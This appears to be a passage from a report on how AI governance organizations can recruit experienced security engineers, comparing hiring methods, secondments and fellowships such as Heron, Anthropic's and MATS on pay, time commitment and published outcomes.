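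Even so, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes recruitment as a continuing challenge. Most published figures are for researchers in general, so they don't show that the institute found it easy to hire security engineers.

A think tank can copy some of this immediately because civil service rules don't bind it. If it takes eight months to fill a post, the delay is mostly its own choice.

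### Start with a senior engineer, or borrow one

An organization that plans to hire several security engineers could first hire a senior one to assess the rest. It would then have to judge expertise itself only once, and the record of someone with 20 years of known work is easier to check than that of someone with five. The institute seems to have tried this in hiring its own security staff. In January 2024, Dstl, the British defense ministry's research laboratory, listed a vacancy for a chief information security officer at the institute, who would "build and lead a team".

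A senior engineer may also want to know that policy staff won't overrule them on technical questions. The AI Security Institute addresses a similar concern in its leadership. *Director AISI*, a job advertisement that puts the institute's total staff at about 200, describes its director and chief research officer as "equal co-leaders". A small think tank could let its security engineer block any report that makes a false technical claim.

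The plan is much less useful to an organization with money for only one post. That organization needs outside assessors instead.

A think tank could have working security engineers from outside the organization assess its candidates. If two assessors each spent two hours per finalist, five finalists would take 20 hours in total, which a think tank could easily pay for. It could choose assessors with a public track record in security, such as reviewers for security conferences. An assessor from a frontier AI company might want to recruit the best candidate for that company, so the think tank should ask about conflicts of interest first.

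Interviewers probably need help from outside assessors. In the EA Forum study, eight accounts described experienced candidates meeting interviewers who were still learning to assess their field. Some interviewers relied heavily on questions written by AI. One organization's work test measured a different skill from the one its job description emphasized. These cases come from work such as operations and communications, but generalists would probably find security engineers even harder to assess. No published comparison shows whether outside assessors improve hiring decisions.

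Several organizations could also share an assessment. One interviewee suggested learning from the former US Presidential Management Fellowship, in which people who passed a single national assessment could apply to any federal agency. A shared security assessment would spare candidates from taking a similar test for each organization. But the organizations would have to agree on what to test, and hardware specialists and infrastructure engineers would need different questions.

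### Write advertisements that engineers recognize

Qualified engineers may also never realize a job is for them, a problem that standard job titles address. Four people in the EA Forum study complained about titles and terms with no equivalent in other industries. Five described jobs that employers had put together from whatever work nobody else was doing.

The Effective Altruism job board lists the institute's opening for a "Staff/Principal Security Engineer, Trust & Risk", who would build automated security controls for AI research. Many technology companies use the ranks "staff" and "principal", so applicants and their future employers can tell how senior the job is.

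A better title won't fix a badly designed job. If an organization wants one person to attack verification schemes, brief legislators and look after staff laptops, it should decide which of these matters most and find someone else for the rest, such as a contractor for the laptops.

Interview questions about values also need attention. Employers have a legitimate reason to ask whether a candidate cares about the work, particularly if the job comes with sensitive access. They could ask what the candidate would do on discovering that the organization's preferred proposal doesn't work. A candidate with honesty and judgment can answer this well, even if they have never been to an AI safety event.

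### Use shorter trials, and pay for them

A paid work trial shows how someone works, which matters most when an employer can't interpret their résumé. One organization in the EA Forum study found that candidates with impressive résumés in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did very well.

Some employers told MATS Research that they would like four-week trials designed purely for hiring, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but get less research from each. Others wanted to watch people for longer, because even three months was often too short to show whether someone could work without close supervision. A trial therefore can't remove all the risk of a bad hire. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, even the best methods of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with job performance.

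A four-week trial suits a person between jobs. A senior security engineer with a job would have to use most of a year's vacation or resign without knowing whether they would be hired, and their employer might forbid outside work. If the organization matched the engineer's normal pay of, for example, $362,500 a year, each trial would cost about $28,000, and trials for five finalists would cost roughly $140,000.

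For engineers who already have a job, a paid exercise over one weekend is probably better. The organization could give each finalist a published design, such as Tee and Happel's method for identifying chips, and ask for the cheapest way to defeat it. An outside assessor would grade the answers. The exercise would use the skill the job needs without exposing anything confidential. It wouldn't show how the candidate gets on with colleagues or copes with a slow legislative process, so references would still matter.

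Paying finalists for the exercise also gives an employer a reason to reject weak applications before the long tests begin. The EA Forum researchers calculate that if 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, they spend 2,000 hours in total, and only four of those hours lead to a job. Even if 90 percent of the applications were careless and AI-written, the serious applicants would spend 200 hours.

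### Part-time posts and secondments

Part-time posts and secondments help engineers who don't want to give up their job, unvested shares or technical practice. In a secondment, an employer lends someone to another organization for a fixed period.

Some employees at the UK's AI Security Institute already see their work as temporary, describing it to The New York Times as a "tour of duty" in government. Many had turned down multimillion-dollar pay at AI companies. In its *Research Director* advertisement, the institute asks for at least 12 months and says it may be able to support a secondment.

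Governments have also agreed on staff exchanges between their institutes. Britain's 2024 partnership with Canada was supposed to create routes for secondments, and a 2026 agreement with Australia will "open the door to staff exchanges", according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. There seem to be no published figures on how many people have moved under either agreement. These exchanges spread expertise between countries but don't bring new people into the field.

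Secondments from private companies could bring in new people, but they create conflicts of interest. An engineer on loan from OpenAI shouldn't test OpenAI's models or help write a rule that OpenAI opposes. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining the institute, at a large cost to himself, but a secondee can't cut ties with an employer in the same way. Cloud providers, banks and security companies would have fewer conflicts, though some of them sell products that a new rule might require.

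A part-time post is simpler to arrange and suits work that comes in bursts, such as reviewing a design before publication. One day a week is probably too little for a post that involves meeting officials at short notice. If the work is substantial, the part-time engineer should help decide which questions to study, because otherwise the role is no different from that of another occasional adviser.

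### People who left government in 2025 and 2026

Cuts to the US federal workforce in 2025 and 2026 put experienced people on the job market. Five interviewees in the EA Forum study said that upheaval in government, nonprofits and large technology companies was freeing up people who wanted work with a purpose. One interviewee with more than 25 years in government described a pool of colleagues who were considering AI safety. Nobody appears to have counted how many of these people are security engineers.

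Security engineers who have worked for the federal government should appeal to governance organizations. MATS Research reports that the main skills gap in governance is knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government, much of which people can't learn from reading. An engineer from a federal security agency may already know which office writes a rule and how long its lawyers will take to review it. Pay is also less of an obstacle for former federal employees.

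Some people in AI safety seem to hold a government background against candidates. In a comment on the study, a public health worker with a career of over 20 years, mostly in government, wrote that several people had called former government employees "too rigid and rule-bound" for AI work. The commenter objected that public health workers often must act quickly with too little information. This is one person's experience, but an employer could easily check whether it rejects former officials more often than other applicants with similar skills.

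Employers who want people with a clearance have limited time to hire engineers who have left cleared jobs, because a clearance is usually easy to reactivate for only 24 months. An engineer who left in April 2025 would reach that limit in April 2027. The limit doesn't matter for public research, but an engineer who hopes to return to classified work may not wait through an eight-month hiring process.

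The UK institute has hired from government as well as from companies. Its staff include people from British intelligence agencies, and Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May 2026, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. These moves kept people inside government, so they may be easier than moving from an agency to a nonprofit.

### Training the existing staff

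An organization that can't hire a security engineer could train its existing staff, who already understand the policy work. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes a course that two people at the UK institute developed to give civil servants a basic understanding of advanced AI. It has reached more than 400 of them.

A basic security course can teach an analyst to ask who controls a machine, but the analyst will still struggle to judge whether the answer is true, so the course can't replace an experienced engineer. Training is most useful as preparation for hiring or consulting a specialist, because staff who know the basics can write a better job description and ask an outside assessor better questions.

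It is probably faster to teach a security engineer about AI governance than to teach a policy analyst security. Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing* thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while their judgment had taken years to develop. The interviewees were talking about operations and management, but the argument seems at least as strong for security.

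One commenter on the article was "pretty skeptical" that a few weeks would be enough without a lot of individual mentoring. The commenter, who used to run a small AI safety group, argued that a specialist such as an accountant may not need to understand much about the field's strategy, but that anyone the organization might promote does. A security engineer could be in either position. An engineer hired to test chip designs can start with little background, but would need a good deal more to decide which designs the organization should recommend.

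### Put the technical work somewhere else

Policy groups could also stop trying to employ many engineers, focus on strategy, and leave the technical work to separate organizations. Chaver describes three forms these technical organizations could take.

| Form | Her example | Who would normally pay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research nonprofit that makes its technology public | Lean FRO | Donors or governments | Companies may not adopt the result |
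| Consultancy that builds to a specification | Amodo Design | The client for each project | Someone else has to write a good specification |
| Startup that sells security technology | Irregular | Customers and investors | It has to build what customers want now |

The last two columns are partly an interpretation of her argument. All three cases would appeal to engineers, who would build things, work beside other engineers and have a job that the rest of the industry understands. An experienced founder could also judge candidates, so the organization would avoid the think tank's main hiring problem.

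Chaver acknowledges that a startup could spend years on more ordinary products, because protection against the most capable state attackers may be far beyond what customers will pay for today. She thinks a startup makes sense when partial improvements are useful in themselves and early sales make the eventual solution cheaper or better. A device that checks compliance with a treaty nobody has signed has no early sales, so a nonprofit or a consultancy with a donor's contract seems more suitable.

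A consultancy is perhaps the easiest form to try. A think tank could pay one to build a prototype of a location check and another to attack it. This would require a contract for a few months instead of a permanent employee, and would give officials a working device to look at. But a think tank that can't tell a good security engineer from a bad one may have the same trouble with contractors. It could ask for a check against ordinary smugglers when the real concern is a foreign government, and receive a prototype that isn't designed for that threat.

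Policy groups would still need engineers if separate organizations did the technical work, but perhaps only one each. That engineer would write the specification, choose the contractors and explain to officials what a successful test did not cover. The role would also ease part of the career worry, because the engineer would be directing technical work and could later describe it that way to a company.

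Some rejected candidates have begun to create their own organizations. In the EA Forum study, five people who had spent a long time on the usual routes into AI safety had turned to independent projects, and some people had registered companies or started consultancies. One interviewee worried that this would produce many disconnected efforts when promising existing projects needed help to grow. For security, the risk is that several small groups each hire one or two of the few qualified engineers, leaving no group with enough of them to attack its own designs properly.

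## Do fellowships bring experienced security engineers in?

Several fellowships and grants are open to experienced security engineers who want to try AI work, but nobody seems to have published how many participants later joined an AI governance organization. The programs differ most in whether engineers have to leave their jobs to take part. The program with the highest stipend leads most directly to a frontier AI company.

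### Terms of the main programs

Heron, which advises security professionals on careers in AI, runs a part-time fellowship with the research group Apart Research. Small teams work with expert advisors on a paper, a prototype or a technical report. According to *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, a listing on Effective Altruism's job board, the program lasts four months, takes 8 to 30 hours a week and pays $1,000 to $2,000 per stage. A second listing there, *AI Security Fellowship*, includes technical AI governance among the project areas. Both listings are labeled as written by AI, so their figures are less reliable than an employer's own. In their application form, Heron and Apart Research ask how many hours a week applicants can spare, which fits the listings, but they don't state the pay or the length.

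Anthropic runs a four-month, full-time fellowship with a security stream. Fellows do a research project with an Anthropic mentor, usually aiming to produce a paper. They need to know Python, and experience breaking into systems or finding vulnerabilities helps. Anthropic looks for people who would be interested in a full-time job there afterward.

MATS Research's fellowship covers technical work and policy. The winter 2027 fellowship runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, with a possible extension of 6 or 12 months, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. The fellowship's security track covers protecting data centers, chips and model weights, and MATS asks for "real depth in systems or security work" in *Systems Security*.

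Some programs teach policy instead. New America, a Washington think tank, offers a fellowship for mid-career security professionals from underrepresented groups. Fellows spend nine months on training and an independent research project, then three months promoting the result, according to the *Fellowship Program Overview*. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and Horizon places people with technical knowledge in government and think tanks.

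Transition grants pay for people's time without requiring them to follow a set program. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* gives the example of a suitable applicant who is a software engineer and wants three months to study for security certifications. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches courses on AI safety, makes similar grants. *Career Transition Grants (AI Safety)*, a copy of the terms in the grant directory Granted AI, lists 6 to 12 months of living costs.

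| Program | Length and hours | Pay | Experience | Can they keep a job? | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 4 months, 8–30 hours a week | $1,000–$2,000 per stage | Strong security or cryptography; no AI needed | Yes, at the lower end of the hours | No figures |
| Anthropic, security | 4 months, 40 hours | $3,850 a week plus benefits | Strong technical background | No | 25–50% of earlier fellows got full-time offers |
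| MATS | 12 weeks, 40 hours; 20 in exceptional cases | $1,600 a week plus housing and travel | None required overall; depth for the security track | Only in exceptional cases | 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in AI safety or security |
| New America | 1 year, hours not stated | Not stated | Mid-career | Apparently | No figures |
| Coefficient Giving grant | Set by applicant | Budget proposed by applicant | Any career stage | Possibly, but other income may reduce the grant | A few named cases |
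| BlueDot grant | 6–12 months, full-time | Living costs | None fixed; BlueDot's own students have an advantage | No | No figures |

### Income, contacts, AI knowledge and policy experience

Anthropic's stipend largely solves the income problem for four months. It is equivalent to about $200,200 a year, slightly more than the top salary for the US government's agent security job. MATS pays the equivalent of $83,200 a year, though its free housing reduces expenses for someone who can move alone. Heron's payments can't replace a salary, but an engineer who takes part in the evenings can keep a salaried job.

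The fellowships are probably most useful for contacts. A fellow who spends four months with a well-known mentor can earn the trusted recommendation that AI safety employers look for. In a survey of MATS alumni from 2025, respondents said the program had helped them by improving their skills (32 people), strengthening their résumé (30), giving them professional connections (24) and providing a reference from their mentor (21), according to an unsigned analysis of MATS data. Grants come with fewer introductions. BlueDot offers some, along with regular check-ins, but Coefficient Giving's recipients mostly have to find their own contacts.

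Senior engineers can learn the basics of AI without leaving their jobs for months to do a fellowship. 80,000 Hours mentions a week-long AI security bootcamp and a BlueDot course. Harriet Farlow, whose company sells a course to corporate security teams, writes in *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* that participants "without fail" finish it alarmed about AI safety. She acknowledges that her impression may be biased, and she doesn't report whether anyone changed jobs. She also finds that interested professionals often can't work out what to do next, because jobs in frontier AI safety tend to be in research organizations with unfamiliar career paths. A fellowship gives them an obvious next step, but they have to work out what to do again when it ends.

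Policy experience is the hardest of the four to get from a research fellowship. An engineer could spend four months at Anthropic improving the isolation of test environments without reading any legislation. MATS comes closer to providing it, because one mentor in its security track is based in Washington and offers technical projects on verifying AI treaties. It also encourages people with a cybersecurity background to apply to its policy track if they write well and know how government works.

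Congressional and government placements should teach the most about policy, since fellows work beside the people who draft and negotiate rules. But a full-time placement has the same drawbacks for an engineer as a think tank job. New America's fellowship may be easier to combine with a career. *Announcing the 2025 #ShareTheMicInCyber Fellows* (2025) lists one of the eight fellows as working at Microsoft and another at Cloudflare. The fellow at Microsoft planned a toolkit for turning regulations into terms engineers can use, which is close to what governance organizations need. However, the eight also included a climate investor and a master's student, so the program defines "security professional" broadly.

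### One engineer, three options

Suppose an engineer with 12 years of experience earns $200,000 a year and has two children. The household spends $9,000 a month. The engineer wants to work on verification and is considering Heron's fellowship, Anthropic's fellowship and a Coefficient Giving grant.

The comparison covers six months, and all figures are before tax. It assumes that Heron's program has three stages at $1,500 each and takes the engineer 12 hours a week. It also assumes that Anthropic's program lasts 17 weeks, followed by about two months of looking for work, and that the grant covers household spending for the whole six months.

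| Over six months | Heron | Anthropic | Coefficient Giving grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary from the current job | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Stipend or grant | $4,500 | $65,450 | $54,000 |
| Compared with staying put | +$4,500 | −$34,550 | −$46,000 |
| Job at the end | The old one | Perhaps a new one | None yet |

During the 17 weeks at Anthropic, the engineer earns as much as before. The engineer loses income only during the job search, so a leave of absence from the old employer would remove most of the risk. An immediate offer from Anthropic would also prevent the loss, but the engineer would then work for a frontier AI company rather than a governance organization. For an engineer with a salary of $362,500, the stipend would replace only about 55 percent of weekly pay, and the engineer could also lose unvested shares.

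Heron's fellowship costs almost nothing but takes a lot of time. Twelve hours a week for 17 weeks is 204 hours, or about five full working weeks, taken from evenings, weekends and family time. At 30 hours a week, the program would be hard to combine with any full-time job. An engineer would also need to check that their current employer allows outside research and doesn't claim ownership of it.

The grant looks worst in the table, but the engineer could spend it at a governance organization. Coefficient Giving funds unpaid internships and periods of exploration, so a think tank with no budget for a security engineer might be able to host one for six months. Coefficient Giving aims to answer within six weeks, so the engineer can wait for a decision before resigning. But the engineer would have to report any part-time consulting, which might reduce the grant, and BlueDot's grant would not allow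 a part-time job at all.

For this engineer, the part-time fellowship is probably the best first step. They can find out whether they like the work while the family keeps its income and health insurance. If the project goes well, they can ask the advisors for introductions and apply for a grant once a think tank has agreed to host them. A younger engineer with savings and no children might reasonably go straight to the full-time program.

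Immigration status could affect an engineer's choice. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, who must already have permission to work in the US, Britain or Canada. MATS can arrange a J-1 visa for the US, but participants on that visa must attend full-time. Heron asks applicants whether they can legally work as contractors, and people whose visas depend on one employer often can't.

### Published outcomes

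Anthropic reports that 25 to 50 percent of fellows in earlier cohorts received full-time offers. In an older posting, with a January 2026 deadline, it gave the figure as "over 40%". The newer range could mean that some cohorts did worse, or just that Anthropic decided to show the variation. Both figures appear to cover all fellows, and Anthropic gives no separate figures for security. An offer from Anthropic is also not a move into governance. Anthropic says it has helped many more fellows go on to other organizations, but it doesn't give a number or name the organizations.

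MATS had 631 alumni by August 2026 and reports that 75 percent of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. In a June announcement, MATS put the share at 80 percent for those who finished before 2025. Recent alumni have had less time to find a job, which may explain the difference. Neither figure separates alumni who had been security engineers from those who had been students, or those who now work at think tanks from those at companies.

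The last distinction matters because "AI safety" covers many jobs at frontier AI companies, and even a single job can be hard to classify. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three early alumni described their work as AI capabilities, meaning that it makes AI more powerful. One of them worked on "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", which someone else might have counted as safety.

MATS's security intake is small. According to MATS's unsigned analysis *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, the program as a whole had 2,203 applicants in summer 2026 and made 126 offers (5.7 percent). The Compute Infrastructure track, which seems to be the forerunner of the security track, had 277 applicants and made 6 offers (2.2 percent). Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of the 277 may have been mainly interested in another. The analysis needs to be read with care because its commentary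 gives Compute Infrastructure higher pass rates than the largest track at most stages, but its table shows lower ones.

Six people could still make a difference. Suppose MATS took six security fellows in each of three cohorts a year, 75 percent stayed in the field, and a third of those chose governance:

18 × 0.75 × ⅓ = 4.5 people a year

Governance organizations may employ only 13 to 20 full-time equivalents on the problems Chaver lists, so four or five more each year would be a large increase. But the one-third share is invented, and some of these fellows could be recent graduates. MATS could measure the share by asking its security alumni where they worked before the fellowship and where they work now.

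Coefficient Giving describes individual recipients' careers instead of reporting rates. Alexandra Souly, formerly a software engineer at Microsoft, used a grant for a master's degree and later joined the UK's AI Security Institute, where she tests AI models. Robi Rahman went from chemical engineering to a research group that tracks AI progress, and then to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team. These careers show that a grant can lead to the kinds of organization that need security engineers. But none of the four recipients Coefficient Giving describes was a security engineer beforehand, and a funder naturally chooses its successes for such a page.

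### Did the program cause the move?

A high placement rate doesn't show that a program caused people to change careers. MATS selects about one applicant in 18, and many of those it selects might have found a job in AI safety anyway. If 75 out of 100 fellows work in the field two years later, but 60 of them would have done so without the fellowship, then the program caused only 15 of the moves.

A grant may also just speed up a move that would have happened anyway. Bryce Cai, another recipient of a Coefficient Giving grant, estimates that he would have moved into AI safety several months later without it. Moving sooner is useful, especially if the work is urgent, but the benefit is much smaller than that of creating a career that would not otherwise have existed. Coefficient Giving funds people only if they can't get enough money elsewhere or if their other funding comes with restrictive conditions.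 This makes its grants more likely to pay for moves that wouldn't otherwise happen, but some recipients might still have saved up and moved later.

Alumni surveys also overrepresent people who are happy with how things turned out, because they are more likely to reply. The 2025 MATS survey had 123 voluntary respondents. According to the survey's analysis, they lean toward engaged and successful alumni, and their answers should be treated as an upper bound on the program's effect. Respondents also had to guess what would have happened without the program, which is difficult even for someone trying to be honest.

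A better test would compare fellows with people who almost became fellows. In summer 2026, MATS put 63 people on a waiting list after mentors had ranked them. It could contact them and the fellows two years later and compare what share of each group works in governance. Mentors ranked the people with offers higher, so the comparison would probably still overstate the program's effect, but much less than the placement rate does.

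The groups are small, however. If the true rate were 75 percent in both, the difference between them could easily reach about 13 percentage points by chance:

2 × √(0.75 × 0.25 × (1/126 + 1/63)) ≈ 0.13

For Compute Infrastructure, mentors ranked 14 people and 6 received offers. With groups of 6 and 8, the same rough formula gives 47 percentage points, so the comparison could detect only a very large effect. To detect a smaller one, MATS would have to combine many cohorts, or several programs would have to pool their records. A lottery among borderline applicants would make the comparison fairer, though mentors may not want to give up choosing their fellows.

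Even a fair comparison would miss some effects on the field. If a think tank has one security post and hires a fellow instead of another qualified engineer, the fellowship has changed who got the job but not how many security engineers work in governance. The gain is greater if the think tank would otherwise have left the post empty, or if it creates a post because it met a fellow worth hiring.

### Are fellowships for the wrong people?

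One objection to fellowships is that they attract junior people, while the shortage is of senior people. A weekly stipend and a desk near a mentor suit a recent graduate better than someone who runs a team of ten. Twelve weeks of training also can't replace ten years of defending large systems. Adding juniors could even make things harder for organizations that already have too few people to supervise them.

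The advice from 80,000 Hours partly supports the objection. It suggests MATS and two similar programs to people early in their careers, and Heron's and Anthropic's fellowships to experienced professionals. MATS looks for more experience in its security track, and says that strong candidates have come from technology companies' security teams, chip design and government security work. But the standard varies by mentor. The MATS page *Keri Warr* describes a project with a senior Anthropic engineer that requires only "non-zero experience" in software, security and machine learning, which a good graduate could have, though it prefers significant depth in two of them.

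The screening may also put applicants with experience outside AI at a disadvantage. For MATS's largest track in 2026, half of the score for technical skill came from machine-learning engineering, 30 percent from software engineering and 20 percent from mathematics, with no separate share for security. Reviewers also multiplied the score for research skill by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the project. A senior security engineer who applied to this track because it had the most places could easily have scored below a doctoral student. These weights make sense for choosing machine-learning researchers, and the analysis doesn't give a formula for the security track.

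Senior engineers may not need a fellowship. 80,000 Hours tells them to apply for jobs immediately, and Chaver also recommends direct applications first, suggesting a transition grant for people who don't yet have a particular job or project in mind. If this advice is right, a fellowship full of juniors is not a failure, since the seniors have gone straight to employers. This argument would be more convincing if governance organizations were known to hire senior engineers quickly, but one organization's hiring process could take eight months, twice as long as Heron's fellowship.

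Today's juniors will eventually be senior, but a graduate who finishes a fellowship in 2027 will not have ten years of experience until 2037. In the meantime, they can do routine work for senior colleagues, such as setting up test equipment or reproducing a published attack. They also need supervision, although perhaps not much. MATS mentors meet their fellows for at least an hour a week, or 12 hours over the program, which is a small commitment for a senior engineer who hopes to recruit one of them.

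Part-time fellowships address the objection best, because experienced people give up so little to join them. Heron requires a strong security background, and its fellows can keep their jobs. Apart Research's *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis* advertises another part-time program, for people who work on specifying what software should do and checking that it does so. Neither program seems to have published how senior its fellows are, so it isn't clear whether the programs attract the people they were designed for.

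Money alone is unlikely to bring in more senior people. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving says that it and other funders don't receive promising applications for most of the projects they want to support, including some in AI security. For a mid-career engineer who could lead such a project, a 12-week course may be less useful than an introduction to a think tank facing the problem and a few paid weeks to work out a plan with its staff. Chaver writes that Coefficient Giving is interested in funding AI risk training for security engineers and places for them to meet and work together. Such a program could require ten years of experience, run one day a week, and place each engineer with a governance organization from the start.
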